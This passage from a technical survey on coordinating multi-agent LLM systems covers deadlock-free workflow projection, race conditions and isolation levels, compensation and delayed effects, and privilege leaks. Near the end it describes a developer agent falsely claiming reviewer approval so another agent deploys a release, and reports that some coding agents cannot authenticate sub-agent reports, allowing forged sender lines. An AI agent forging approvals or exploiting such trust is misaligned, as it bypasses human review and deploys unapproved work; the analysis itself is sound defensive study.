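if ok@Reviewer then {
  msg Build(release) -> Tool(release)
  act Tool: result = deploy(release)
} else { epsilon }
```

This has the same structure as *G*, which could not be projected onto the tool. ZipperGen accepts it, because the owner of a decision automatically sends the outcome to every other participant that appears in either branch. The generated programs are:

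| Participant | Generated program |
|---|---|
| Build | Send the release to Reviewer, then wait for the decision. If it is true, send the release to Tool. |
| Reviewer | Receive the release, review it, and send the decision to Build and Tool. |
| Tool | Wait for Reviewer's decision. If it is true, receive the release from Build and deploy it. |

These control messages carry "true" or "false" and a tag that identifies the decision. Ordinary messages cannot carry such a tag, so participants cannot confuse the two kinds of message.

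Bollig and colleagues use a small loop to show why some kind of control message is necessary. *A* tosses a coin until it shows tails, and *B* must perform one step for each pass through the loop. The workflow contains no messages and *B* cannot see the coin, so *B* cannot tell when to stop. In the generated programs, *A* sends *B* a message before each pass saying whether to go on. If the loop runs five times, *B* receives five "true" messages and one "false".

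Control messages also keep messages in the right order. In another example, a planner sends a plan to a human reviewer and to an executor, and an orchestrator combines the reviewer's critique with the executor's result. In some runs the planner skips the review. If the orchestrator handled whichever message arrived first, it could take the result before the critique, and the run could no longer finish as the workflow requires. In the generated program, the planner uses a control message to tell the orchestrator whether to wait for a critique.

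The same example shows that a workflow can be free of deadlock and still unsafe. The executor doesn't wait for the reviewer, so it may have carried out the plan before the reviewer reads it. A release team with this layout could publish releases that were still under review. But if the workflow puts approval before deployment, the generated programs keep that order.

### The theorems and their proofs

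Let *D*ₚ be the programs generated from a workflow *P*, let ⟦·⟧ stand for the set of complete executions, and let "erase" remove the control messages from an execution. For every workflow whose messages, actions and conditions have matching types, Bollig and colleagues prove two statements:

1. For every *M* in ⟦*P*⟧, there is an *M̂* in ⟦*D*ₚ⟧ with erase(*M̂*) = *M*.
2. For every *M̂* in ⟦*D*ₚ⟧, erase(*M̂*) is in ⟦*P*⟧.

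Statement 1 means that the agents can do everything the workflow describes, and statement 2 means that they do nothing else. Statement 2 matters more for safety because if no execution of the workflow deploys a release before its approval, no execution of the generated programs does either. Mallick and Chebolu's translation from FIPA to µACP has only the equivalent of statement 1.

The programs are also deadlock-free, meaning that every partial execution can be extended to a complete one. The proof is hardest for workflows of the form *P*₁;*P*₂, because some agents may start *P*₂ while others are still running *P*₁. The "Zipper lemma", which gives the system its name, shows that the slower agents can always finish *P*₁ in a way that fits what the faster ones have already done in *P*₂.

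Projection is also cheap. If the workflow has |*P*| elements and *n* participants, the generated programs together have at most

$$n|P| + 2(n-1)|P|$$

elements, which is O(*n*|*P*|). A workflow with 20 elements and three participants produces at most 140. With seven participants the limit is 380, so the programs grow far more slowly than a model checker's state space.

Bollig and colleagues formalised all their definitions and checked all their results in the proof assistant Lean 4. This is a considerable advantage, given the trouble with the original proof for multiparty session types. The proofs cover the mathematical workflows and programs. ZipperGen's Python code follows the same structure, but a bug in it could still cause a deadlock.

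### Workflows written by a language model

When a developer does not know in advance which steps a task will need, ZipperGen can have a language model write the workflow during the run. The model receives the task, the input values, the names of the available workers and a list of permitted actions. By default it may only arrange these actions in sequence, but a developer can also allow decisions, loops and new actions. ZipperGen checks the workflow's syntax, types and use of variables, and sends any errors back to the model. It then projects and runs the workflow. The model never has to make separately written programs fit together, and every workflow that passes the checks has the same guarantee against deadlock as one written by hand.

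Bollig and colleagues tried this on a small arithmetic task. Each model had to split the calculation of (2−4)·(2+3) + 3/(3−*x*) among three calculators, with *x* equal to 2 or 3. For *x* = 3 the last term divides by zero, and the instructions defined the whole result as 0. Each model had ten runs of up to eight attempts each.

| Model | Accepted at the first attempt | Accepted within eight attempts | Correct result |
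|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All 28 accepted workflows ran to the end, but six gave the wrong answer, −10, because they replaced only the division with 0. All ten of GPT-4.1's workflows were valid, but four gave the wrong answer, so acceptance is weak evidence that a workflow does its job. These models are old, and current ones would probably write valid and correct workflows much more often.

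A valid workflow that leaves out the review would be a more worrying mistake for the release team. A generated workflow cannot touch the variables of the workflow around it, but its actions can affect the outside world. A developer should therefore keep the deploy tool off the planner's list of actions and put the review and the deployment in a fixed outer workflow.

### Hanging tools, crashes and lost messages

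The theorems assume that channels deliver every message in order and never fill up. They cover only finite executions in which nothing crashes and every action returns. Real systems can break each of these assumptions.

If the deploy tool never returns, every agent that needs its result waits forever. Formally this is not a deadlock, because the partial execution could be extended by a step in which the tool returns a result. Bollig and colleagues leave such calls, and the timeouts needed to deal with them, to future work.

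A developer can put a timeout inside an action, so that it always returns either a result or "timed out", and the action's owner then decides what to do next. The theorems cover such a workflow. But as with a cancelled MCP request, the deployment may still go through after the timeout, so the agent has to check whether the release is out before it tries again. Waiting for another agent's message is a bigger problem, because the grammar has no construct for a timeout on a message. If the reviewer agent crashes before it sends its decision, the build agent and the deploy tool both wait forever.

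ZipperGen protects against crashes mainly by recording messages, decisions and the results of actions in a database. After a restart, the system replays this history and continues from there, so people don't have to repeat their approvals. If the crash comes after a tool has acted but before the result is recorded, the tool may act twice unless it can detect the repeated call.

A lost control message has the same effect as a crashed sender. ZipperGen runs all the agents as threads of one Python program, where loss is unlikely. Agents on different machines would need a transport layer that resends lost messages and keeps them in order. *FTMPST* handles some of these faults in the types. Where communication is less reliable, a choice has a default branch, which the receiver can take if it stops waiting for the sender.

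The release team's first deadlock can also recur inside the actions. If taking a lock is an opaque action, each agent can hold one lock while its next action waits for the lock the other holds. Neither action returns, and the theorems do not apply. ZipperGen's grammar has no locks, so the workflow has to use messages to decide whose turn it is.

Loops need similar care. A reviewer agent that rejects every version keeps the team busy forever without violating deadlock freedom, because each partial run could still end with approval. In Bollig and colleagues' main example, two language models compare medical diagnoses until they agree, and a counter limits the number of rounds. If they still disagree after the last round, the answer is "unknown".

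### Pact and agents with different interests

ZipperGen relies on agents following the programs it generates. This is reasonable for the release team, whose agents all have the same owner, but not for a restaurant's agent that buys ingredients from a supplier's agent, because each side may follow the protocol only as long as it benefits from doing so. *Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026) covers this case by extending choreographies, which are global programs from which software generates each participant's program. ZipperGen's workflows are closely related to choreographies.

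In the bookshop example, an ordinary choreography has the buyer send a title, the seller look up the price, and the buyer accept if the price is below a fixed budget. Pact replaces both fixed rules with a "choose" operation, which leaves the seller free to set any price and the buyer free to refuse it. A "values" declaration states what a participant cares about, such as the book's quality, but not how much, because no sensible negotiator would reveal that honestly. Anything that neither side controls, such as the book's quality, is a choice by a third participant, "world", and each side supplies its own beliefs about it. The protocol is then a game in the mathematical sense, and an agent can calculate whether taking part is worthwhile.

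Gopinathan and colleagues built a solver that does this by having each side simulate the other. A naive buyer takes a high price as a sign of quality and becomes more likely to accept as the price rises. The seller anticipates this and charges high prices for good and bad books alike. When the buyer reasons through more levels, the price affects its decision less. This resembles Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot judge quality and so cannot trust the price.

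A deadlock check would find nothing wrong with a protocol in which the buyer pays and receives nothing, so this kind of analysis can reveal problems that the other methods miss. The solver calculates how likely the buyer should be to accept each price. An agent could follow these probabilities instead of relying on a language model that a persuasive seller might sway. But the work is at an early stage. Gopinathan and colleagues have not yet defined Pact's meaning formally or proved that the translation into games is correct, and they report results for only one small market.

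### Compared with model checking

Projection needs a global protocol from the start. If a team already has separately written agents, a model checker can examine them as they are, while ZipperGen would require rewriting them. For a new system, both people and language models would probably find it easier to write one global protocol than several programs that have to agree.

Projection also rules out classes of mistakes in advance, whereas a model checker would have to find them one at a time. The two main deadlock patterns in Xia and colleagues' TraceFix protocols, waiting for the wrong message and stopping too early, cannot occur in a ZipperGen workflow, because only the agent that owns a decision makes it and every affected agent receives the outcome.

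Model checking covers more kinds of systems and properties than projection. It can handle locks, limited queues and crashes if the developer includes them in the model, and it can test any safety property, such as "no release goes out without approval". Projection guarantees only that the agents follow the workflow and can always finish it. A developer can combine the two methods by checking the approval rule on the global workflow. By statement 2, the result also holds for the generated programs.

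The main drawback of projection is that it makes agents less flexible. In ZipperGen, the workflow fixes the order in which each agent receives its messages. A data analyst agent that serves four researchers has to answer them in that order, even if the first is slow and the other three are ready. Bollig and colleagues plan to relax this restriction with coregions, parts of a chart in which messages may arrive in any order. An agent also cannot contact another agent unless the workflow provides for it, so an agent that discovers an unexpected problem may be unable to report it.

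How much this matters depends on the task. Microsoft's *Conductor*, a tool for running fixed workflows of agents, is based on the view that many of the most useful workflows have a known structure, and that letting a language model plan them adds cost, delay and unpredictability. Exploratory tasks are better suited to planning during the run. A release process is largely known in advance, so the team would lose little by fixing the steps from review to deployment. The developer agent could still decide how to investigate a bug.

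## Finding races on shared data and tool effects

A team of agents can be free of deadlock and still write wrong data because of a race. To find the race, a model checker needs a property that distinguishes right results from wrong ones. In the release team's case, the version file starts at 7 and the developer agent and the build agent each add 1, so the property could be "when both agents have finished, the file contains 9". If each agent reads in one step and writes in another, four of the six possible interleavings violate this property, because both agents read 7 and write 8, and one update is lost.

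The long model calls that Yang and colleagues describe make this fault much more likely when they come between the read and the write. Suppose other agents change the file once a minute on average, at random moments. The chance that the number changes during a gap of *g* seconds is then

$$1-e^{-g/60},$$

which is about 0.008% for a gap of five milliseconds and 39% for 30 seconds.

The simplest fix for the version file is a tool that increments the number and returns the new value in one step, so no other agent can act in between. This does not work when an agent has to think about what it has read before it writes, as when revising a document.

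### Serializability, snapshot isolation and write skew

A concurrent run is serializable if its outcome matches that of running the same agents one after another, in some order. Both orders leave 9 in the version file, so a run that leaves 8 is not serializable. A developer can therefore test for races by comparing a run's outcome with those of the serial runs, without having to describe the correct result.

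Databases also offer weaker guarantees, called isolation levels, which allow some interference in exchange for speed. Under one of these, snapshot isolation, each transaction (a group of reads and writes that belong together) reads from a snapshot of the data taken when the transaction starts. If two overlapping transactions write the same item, only the first to commit (make its changes final) succeeds, and the other must restart. This prevents the lost update in the version file.

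Snapshot isolation still allows write skew, in which two transactions read overlapping data but write different items. Suppose the release team must always keep one old release as a fallback, and releases 5 and 6 are both available. The developer agent sees that 6 is there and deletes 5, while the build agent sees that 5 is there and deletes 6. Because they write to different items, both transactions commit, and the team has no fallback. In a serial run, the second agent would have seen that only one release was left. In the canary that Lyu and colleagues recorded, each agent likewise relied on something the other was changing, and they wrote to different objects.

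### Khan's four anomalies

Khan adapts these ideas to agents by dividing each operation into three phases. In the read phase, the agent records the values it needs and the list of available tools. In the generation phase, the language model works out what to do. In the write phase, the agent commits all its changes to shared data at once. The number of operations committed so far serves as the clock.

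The most important of the four anomalies is stale generation, the formal version of the stale read. It occurs when operations *i* and *j* belong to different agents, *i* reads an item *c* that *j* writes, and

$$\mathrm{read\_time}_i<\mathrm{write\_time}_j<\mathrm{write\_time}_i,\qquad \mathrm{read}_i(c)\neq \mathrm{written}_j(c).$$

All four losing interleavings of the version file fit this definition. In each one, an agent reads 7 at time 0 and commits at time 2, after the other agent has written 8 at time 1. The definition covers more than lost updates, because *i* does not have to write *c* itself. A build agent that copies an outdated version number into the release notes also counts.

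| Anomaly | Trace in Khan's model | Example in the release team |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | Agent 2 reads an empty item, agent 1 writes to it, agent 2 commits | The release notes name the wrong version |
| Phantom tool | An agent plans to use tool 1, tool 1 disappears from the list, the agent commits its plan | The build agent calls a deploy tool that the server has withdrawn |
| Causal cascade | One agent writes a value, another reads it and commits, then the system cancels only the first agent's write | The notes describe a code change that the developer agent has taken back |
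| Tool-effect reordering | An agent issues two writes, and the system applies the second one first | The release goes out before the database is ready for it |

Some matches are harmless. For example, swapping an agent's writes to two unrelated files counts as reordering, even though their order makes no difference. Causal cascades are harder to recognise because the log must record which operations the system cancelled and which agents had used their results. When a log lacks this information, Khan's detector flags any value that an agent read but no surviving operation wrote. This finds every cascade, but it also flags initial values that nobody logged.

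Khan also used TLC to test whether it is enough for each agent to start from a correct snapshot. TLC found a counterexample after exploring 1,934 states. Every value was correct when the agent read it, but one had changed by the time the agent committed. The system therefore has to check the values again when the agent commits or prevent them from changing until then.

### Five consistency levels and their proofs

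Khan arranges the protections in five levels, each of which includes those below it.

| Level | Newly excluded | How a system can exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | No protection |
| 1 | Stale generation | Lock what an agent reads, or check at the commit that it has not changed |
| 2 | Causal cascade | Record whose results each agent used, and cancel dependent operations too |
| 3 | Tool-effect reordering | Apply effects in the order in which the agent issued them |
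| 4 | Phantom tool | Check at the commit that the tool is unchanged, or keep using the version the agent saw |

The order of the levels is a practical choice. The four anomalies can be added one at a time in 24 different orders, and Khan does not claim that this one is best. A team that rarely cancels work but whose MCP servers often change their tools may need level 4's protection more than level 2's. Using the old version of a tool helps only if the server can still run it.

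The proofs consist of 274 statements checked with Verus, a verifier for Rust code. Khan proved that the detectors report an anomaly exactly when a log fits that anomaly's definition, using the looser definition for causal cascades. Khan also proved that three runtimes, the programs that carry out the agents' operations, prevent stale generation. One uses locks, and the other two check at the commit whether anything the agent read has changed. One of those two skips this check for operations that write nothing, so its proof holds only if every operation writes something.

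Khan also verified executable code for levels 2 to 4. In tests with artificial schedules, the relevant anomaly occurred in all 1,000 runs without protection and in none of the runs with it. Khan then tried level 2 on 600 sessions with three real models, in which a planner wrote a plan, an executor acted on it, and a supervisor could withdraw it. Supervisors withdrew 120 plans. The executor's result always remained after a withdrawal when there was no protection, and the level 2 runtime always removed it.

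The level 1 runtimes, which Khan calls "deployed", are reference programs that Khan wrote, so the theorems do not cover unmodified frameworks. The theorems also assume that Rust's standard locks work correctly. In practice, the detectors can examine only reads that appear in the log. Lyu and colleagues note that S-Bus, another of Khan's systems, could not observe 74% of the reads in a coding workload.

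### How often it happens and what prevention costs

Khan measured stale generation in three AutoGen workloads, with 100 GPT-4o sessions for each. Two were designed to produce very low and very high rates. Stale generation occurred in 1% of sessions in the first, where an executor waited for a planner, and in 100% in the second, where an editor and a reviewer both had to read a document before either changed it. In the third, where three agents reported, prioritised and resolved a support ticket, it occurred in 35%. None of these figures measures how common the fault is in practice.

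Khan then ran the workloads again with three runtimes.

| Runtime | Editor and reviewer | Planner and executor | Support ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Locks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Snapshot isolation | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Khan's "snapshot isolation" is stricter than the textbook version because it checks everything the agent read as well as what it wrote. The remaining 3% came from sessions in which one agent read a ticket, another then revised it, and the first passed along its decision without writing anything. This runtime skips operations without writes, so it never checked that decision.

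The editor and reviewer had zero stale reviews under both protections only because each protection discarded the reviewer's result in every session. A useful system would have to run the reviewer again, which requires another model call.

Locks raised the cost of a support-ticket session from 0.32 to 0.52 cents with GPT-4o, a factor of 1.6. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 it rose from 1.24 to 2.77 cents, a factor of 2.2, and Khan gives 2.3 as the upper bound. Locks added little or nothing to the cost of the other two workloads.

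Khan detected no overhead from snapshot isolation when comparing separate groups of sessions. In a more sensitive comparison of 30 matched pairs, snapshot isolation used about 8% more tokens on the planner workload. However, the runtime in that experiment aborted operations at random with a fixed probability of 5%, so the 8% partly depends on the probability Khan chose.

A third experiment gives a better guide. In 155 paired sessions, Khan varied how often GPT-4o mini agents collided, and the extra token cost closely followed

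$$0.1\%+108\%\times\text{abort rate}.$$

Each abort therefore adds about one repeated generation. If 10% of operations abort, the agents use about 11% more tokens, and at 50% they use about 54% more. Lyu and colleagues found a larger increase with a similar method, which used 1.83 times the tokens of a serial run because each abort threw away an agent's work on a whole task. The number of tokens wasted by an abort thus depends on how much work an agent does between commits.

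### Deterministic generation

Khan's proofs hold whatever values the agents write, so they don't depend on the assumption that the same input always gives the same output. The assumption matters when interpreting an alarm, because if it holds, a single replay with the newer value is enough to show whether the stale value changed the result.

With a real model, a different answer in the replay may be due to chance. A run without an alarm is also weak evidence about the next run, because the model may read or write different items. Workflow engines that record and replay finished steps do not remove this uncertainty, because the model's first answer is still unpredictable.

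A developer can use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, to calculate how many repeated calls are needed. About 185 independent trials are enough to estimate how often a stale value changes the decision to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. Khan left a machine-checked version of such a bound to future work because Verus lacks the necessary probability theory.

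### Lost updates in deer-flow and Letta

LangGraph stores shared data in named channels, and by default each channel keeps only the last value. If two parallel steps write to the same channel, LangGraph stops with an error. Khan found issues or pull requests that mention this error in 34 repositories outside LangChain, the company behind LangGraph. LangGraph does not raise an error if a later step overwrites an earlier value.

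This happened in ByteDance's deer-flow, where users saw a to-do list while the agents were working, but it disappeared when they finished. A later step had sent an update with an empty list, and the default channel replaced the full list with the empty one. Khan reproduced the loss without any model calls. A different order would have preserved the list, but the steps always ran in the same order, so this bug does not depend on timing and an ordinary test can catch it.

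The fix was a reducer, a function that combines a new value with the old one. With deer-flow's own reducer, both items in Khan's test were kept. But another LangChain component declared the same channel with a different type, so adding the reducer caused a new error, and removing it brought the old bug back. All components that use a channel must declare the same way of combining its updates.

Khan proved that a channel never loses an update if it appends every one. Appending suits a to-do list better than a version file. If the two agents each sent "+1" instead of "8", a reducer could add the updates and reach 9, but the total would not identify which number belonged to each agent's release.

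Letta, which lets several agents share a block of memory, has a similar fault that does depend on timing. Khan asked four agents to add their next step to a shared plan at the same time. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared. Letta's documentation warns of this and advises developers to give each agent its own section.

### Tool calls that take effect out of order

A single agent can also cause a race if its model requests several tool calls in one reply. LangGraph's ToolNode, the component that runs these calls, starts them all at once. It returns the results in the order the model requested them, but each call's effects happen whenever that call finishes.

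Khan tested this with five tools that had to create a database, update its structure, load data, build a search index and let users in, in that order. Khan simulated the delays and effects, but ToolNode and the models' requests were real. GPT-4o mini requested several calls at once in all 30 runs, and they took effect out of order in 22, including all 18 runs in which it requested all five together. In some cases the tools let users in before the database existed. Llama 3.2 grouped its calls in three of 30 runs, two of which went wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 never grouped them in 60 runs, so the fault did not appear. A team could therefore introduce this race by switching models.

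The conversation record does not show the fault, because it listed the results in the intended order in all 33 runs with grouped calls. To find the fault, a developer has to either check the external state or log the time of each effect.

Khan's fix runs the calls one at a time, in the order the model requested them, which removed the fault in all 33 runs. Khan also proved that a system can run calls in parallel and release their effects in order. But this requires the system to be able to hold back a tool's effects after the tool finishes, and ToolNode's tools act while they run.

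Running calls in order is not enough if the model needs the first result to write the second request. In *How to specify sequential tool execution*, a question on LangChain's forum, mhgrove describes such a case, and the suggested fix was a setting that disables parallel tool calls. The model then gets each result before it makes its next request. Strands Agents, another agent framework, has a sequential executor for cases where a later tool depends on a side effect of an earlier one. In *Controlled Tool Calling in LangChain*, a developer's browser tools interfered with each other. Disabling parallel calls didn't help, so the developer put a lock around each tool, which stops calls from overlapping but does not by itself put them in the right order.

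### CoAgent and the agent's own judgment

The two standard ways to make agents serializable are locks and optimistic control, in which agents run freely and any agent that relied on outdated data starts again. Lyu and colleagues found that locks often led to deadlock, while optimistic control averaged 0.95 aborts per trial and took longer than running the agents one after another.

Their system, CoAgent, instead tells an agent what has changed and lets it decide whether this matters. If another agent adds a line to a log that the agent once scanned, it can usually ignore the change. If the change does matter, the agent can often repair one action instead of repeating the whole task. CoAgent's protocol works as follows:

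1. The framework gives each agent a rank at the start. The final result should be the same as if the agents had run one after another in this order.
2. When an agent reads an item, it gets the value left by agents of lower rank and by itself. The framework hides changes by agents of higher rank.
3. Writes take effect immediately. If a write arrives after one from a higher-ranked agent, the framework undoes the higher-ranked write and applies the two in the right order. It can skip this if the higher-ranked write would have replaced the whole value anyway.
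4. If a lower-ranked agent changes something that a higher-ranked agent has already read, the framework notifies the higher-ranked agent, which then keeps, changes or withdraws the affected actions.

Suppose the developer agent has rank 1, the build agent has rank 2, and both have read 7. If the build agent writes 8 first and the developer agent then writes 8, the framework notifies the build agent, which should change its number to 9. Notifications only go from lower to higher ranks, so the two agents cannot keep correcting each other forever.

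Lyu and colleagues compared the methods on the canary task.

| Method | Time | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 31.8 s | No |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Yes |
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Yes |
| Locks | 53.1 s | Yes |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | Yes |

With CoAgent, the canary agent learned that the faulty image had changed and corrected only that setting. This took 6.4 seconds, compared with about 29 seconds for the restart under optimistic control.

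Across ten workloads with ten trials each, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in sequence and used 1.15 times as many tokens. It was correct about 5% less often, because in five of the 100 trials an agent misjudged whether a notification it received mattered. The trials used a cheap model, DeepSeek v4 flash, and Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better. With only 100 trials, the true error rate could be between about 2% and 11%. Each trial had only two agents. If every conflict carried an independent 5% risk, a run with ten conflicts would go wrong about 40% of the time.

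CoAgent's proof of serializability does not cover these errors because it assumes that agents always judge notifications correctly. Locks and optimistic concurrency control do not need this assumption. An agent that wrongly ignores a notification still reports success, so the error may go unnoticed. For important data, a developer could add a commit-time check that does not depend on the model.

The proof also assumes that every tool declares which objects it reads and changes. If a declaration omits an object, the framework cannot notify the agents that depend on that object. CoAgent can have a second agent write these tools and their declarations. This agent built 25 tools over 71 server-maintenance tasks. Twelve of the tools make changes, and each of those has a working undo. The tasks ran one at a time, so they do not show whether the declarations are complete enough to prevent races.

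### Separate copies and compensation

Giving each agent its own copy of the data avoids interference while the agents work, but the system still has to merge the copies. This works well for source code if the team tests the merged version. A merge program such as Git's compares lines of text, so it can miss conflicts in what the text means. In the version file, both agents change the same line from 7 to 8. Git merges identical changes without a warning, so two releases get the same number. Lyu and colleagues add that many live systems, such as a running cluster, cannot be copied and merged.

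Another approach is to repair the damage afterwards. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply the saga, a database technique from 1987, to teams of agents. A saga pairs each step *T* with a compensating step *C* that reverses its effect. If the fourth step fails, the system runs

$$T_1,\;T_2,\;T_3,\;C_3,\;C_2,\;C_1.$$

In one travel example, the agents book a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne and a hotel in Cologne. If the last booking fails, the system cancels the train, the first hotel and the flight, possibly for a fee.

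A saga starts compensation only when something fails, so it would leave the duplicate number in the version file, where both writes succeed. Other agents can also use a result before the system cancels it, which is how a causal cascade begins. Compensation can also cause a race. Suppose the build agent raises the version from 7 to 8 and the developer agent then raises it to 9. If the build agent's task fails and the system restores the 7, it also erases the developer agent's update. CoAgent avoids this by undoing later writes first.

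The evidence for SagaLLM is mostly about planning. In one test, a delayed flight forced a family to rearrange a Thanksgiving dinner, and Claude 3.7 produced a plan that left the oven unattended. SagaLLM added separate agents that tracked such constraints and checked the plan. This supports independent checking, but it does not test what happens when several agents change the same booking. Lyu and colleagues point out that SagaLLM neither enforces nor proves serializability across several agents.

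### Delayed effects for payments and emails

No compensating step can make a customer forget an email. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, therefore delay such effects until the work they depend on is final. Their system puts an adapter, a small program, between the agent and each tool, and the adapter assigns the tool's effects to one of three main classes:

- Reversible effects, such as a refundable booking, happen immediately. If the transaction fails, the system reverses them.
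- Bufferable effects, such as a change to a local file, wait in temporary storage until the commit.
- Irreversible effects, such as an email or a bank transfer, also wait. The agent only receives a message that the call is in the queue.

Each transaction *T* has a number *e*(*T*), and lower numbers go first. When an agent has finished its calls, the system closes the list of items the transaction has read or changed. For each item *r*, a counter called the frontier shows how far earlier work on it has progressed. The transaction can commit only when

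$$\mathrm{frontier}(r)\geq e(T)\quad\text{for every item } r \text{ on its list},$$

which means that all earlier transactions on those items have finished. If one of them changed something that *T* had read, the system aborts *T* and the agent tries again.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with an email that the system should not send because its transaction had failed. They ran 500 trials across five causes of failure, including a stale read and a timeout.

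| Method | Emails wrongly sent |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 of 500 |
| Compensation | 400 of 500 |
| Restarting from a saved state | 200 of 500 |
| No protection | 500 of 500 |
| Atomix with the email in the wrong class | 300 of 500 |

Atomix sent no invalid emails and, like all the other methods, still delivered every valid one. Two older techniques also sent no invalid emails, but they needed more code for each tool.

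Atomix also prevented stale writes when four agents changed the same orders. It had no violations in 100 runs, while locking each call separately allowed 4.9 per run. Separate locks protect the read and the write, but not the time the model runs between them. One lock for the whole workflow was equally safe, but it made agents wait even when they were working on different orders.

Atomix depends heavily on its adapters, as the result for misclassified emails shows. In another test, adapters that listed too few of the affected items allowed 66 violations in 200 trials. The orchestrator also has to move the frontiers correctly, and an agent that hangs can hold up all the agents behind it. If a transaction contains two irreversible effects, the first may succeed and the second fail, leaving the work half done. Atomix can report this but can't prevent it unless the outside services support a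 joint commit.

An effect also cannot be delayed if the agent needs its result to continue. For example, an agent that must know whether a payment succeeded before it orders the goods cannot proceed while the payment is only queued. The developer can split the task so that the first transaction ends with the payment and the second starts once the result is known.

The choice of method depends mainly on whether someone can undo the effect.

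| Data or effect | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Counter or version number | One tool call that reads and writes | Agents that bypass the tool |
| Source code and documents | Separate copies, then a merge and tests | Conflicts of meaning that the merge misses |
| Live systems with reliable undo | CoAgent's notifications | An agent that misjudges a notification |
| Refundable bookings | Compensation, with a check for stale reads | Fees, and other agents that used the booking |
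| Payments, emails and physical actions | Delay until earlier work is final | A wrongly classified tool |

CoAgent also delays emails and payments by refusing each call until every agent of lower rank has committed. The release team's deploy tool should be delayed in the same way, because users may download a faulty release before anyone can withdraw it. The approval for a deployment is more likely to be out of date after a delay, so the tool has to check it again just before deploying.

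## Checking for privilege leaks

To search for privilege leaks, a model must record which powers each agent holds, who granted them, and which release each approval covers. The release team's earlier models left these variables out. Once they are added, a model checker can look for leaks the same way it looks for deadlocks. Leaks of secret information are harder to find because a checker can't detect them from any single state of the system.

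### The confused deputy

Only the build agent may call the deploy tool. Suppose the developer agent falsely tells the build agent that the reviewer agent has approved release 8, and the build agent deploys it. The developer agent has then got its release out without calling the tool. Security researchers call the build agent here a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

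To find this leak, the model has to record who sent each approval, and the property to check is "every deployment follows an approval sent by the reviewer agent". Checking "only the build agent calls the deploy tool" would miss the leak, because that property holds in this run. The build agent trusts the wrong sender whatever order the steps run in, so the leak doesn't depend on timing.

In real systems, an agent may be unable to tell who sent a message. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined how three coding agents receive reports from their sub-agents. In Codex CLI, the language model cannot distinguish a forged sender line from a real one. Claude Code rewrites forged headers and Gemini CLI escapes the report as JSON, but none of the three authenticates the sender. The π-calculus model of the approval gave the build agent and the reviewer agent a private channel, so nobody could forge the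 answer. A model of these coding agents would have to let any sub-agent write any sender's name.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a confused deputy in proxy servers, which forward requests to an outside service. If the proxy uses one identity for all its clients, the service may have a record of the user's earlier consent and skip the consent prompt when a different client requests access. The proxy must therefore record consent separately for each client. The same guide forbids a server from accepting access tokens that were not issued for it. Servers must also not treat possession of an identifier, such as a shopping cart number, as proof of identity. In a model, knowing an identifier must therefore never be enough to enable a step.

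### Delegation beyond what was granted

Let *own*[*a*] be the powers that the team's owner assigned to agent *a*, and let *G*[*a*][*b*] be the powers that *a* has handed to *b*. The build agent *B* owns "test" and "deploy", the developer agent *D* owns "edit", and the reviewer agent *R* owns "read". At the start, nobody has delegated anything. The invariant is that agents hand on only what they hold:

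$$\forall a,b:\quad G[a][b]\;\subseteq\;\mathit{own}[a]\,\cup\,\bigcup_{c}G[c][a].$$

If the software accepts any delegation without checking what the sender holds, two steps break the invariant:

1. *B* hands "test" to *D*, so that *D* can investigate a failing test.
2. *D* gives part of the work to *R* and hands it "test" and "deploy". But *D* holds only "edit" and "test".

TLC would report an even shorter trace, in which *D* hands on "deploy" before it has received anything.

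Suppose the software now rejects any delegation of a power that the sender doesn't hold. If agents can also withdraw powers, three steps still break the invariant:

1. *B* hands "test" to *D*.
2. *D* hands "test" to *R*, which the software allows.
3. *B* withdraws "test" from *D*. *R* still has it.

If *B* had withdrawn the power before step 2, the software would have stopped *D* from passing it on, so this leak is also a race. To repair it, the software has to either apply a withdrawal to everyone further down the chain or make each power expire soon after it is granted.

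If *B* gave *D* the power to deploy when the job required only testing, the invariant would still hold, because *B* has that power. Catching this requires a record of what the job needs. AGNTCY points out that an A2A task has no field for its objective and that a message does not name the skill it invokes, so the receiving agent has to infer both from free text. AGNTCY sketches an extension in which the sender declares the operation it wants. The receiver may use this declaration only to narrow what the sender was already allowed to do, since a sender could otherwise declare powers it doesn't have.

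Other proposals build the limit into the credentials. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for agents on different networks, each credential in a delegation chain can only keep or narrow the powers of the one before. Software that checks these credentials would reject the delegation of "deploy" in the first trace. A draft extension to the OAuth authorization standard, the IETF's *OAuth2.0 Ext. for Multi-Agent Collab* (2026), sets a limit for a whole group of agents that each member's permissions must stay within. This protects the release team less tightly, because the group limit has to include "deploy" and the authorization server must still make sure that only the build agent gets it.

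### Approving version 8 and deploying version 9

For the stale approval, let *approved* be the set of versions that the reviewer agent has approved and *deployed* the set of versions that users can download. The invariant is

$$\mathit{deployed}\subseteq\mathit{approved}.$$

The version file contains 8, which the reviewer agent has just approved. Three steps remain. The build agent checks that the current version is approved, then tells the tool to deploy the current version. The developer agent changes the code and raises the version to 9, either before, between or after those two steps.

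| When the developer agent makes its change | Result |
|---|---|
| Before the check | The check finds that 9 has no approval, and nothing goes out |
| Between the check and the deployment | The check passes for 8, and the tool deploys 9 |
| After the deployment | The tool deploys 8 |

The violating trace has four steps: approve version 8, check version 8, change to version 9, deploy version 9. If the system stores the approval without a version number, a change before the check causes the same leak.

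If the reviewer agent can withdraw an approval, doing so after a proper deployment would break the invariant. In that case, the model should record at each deployment whether the approval was valid.

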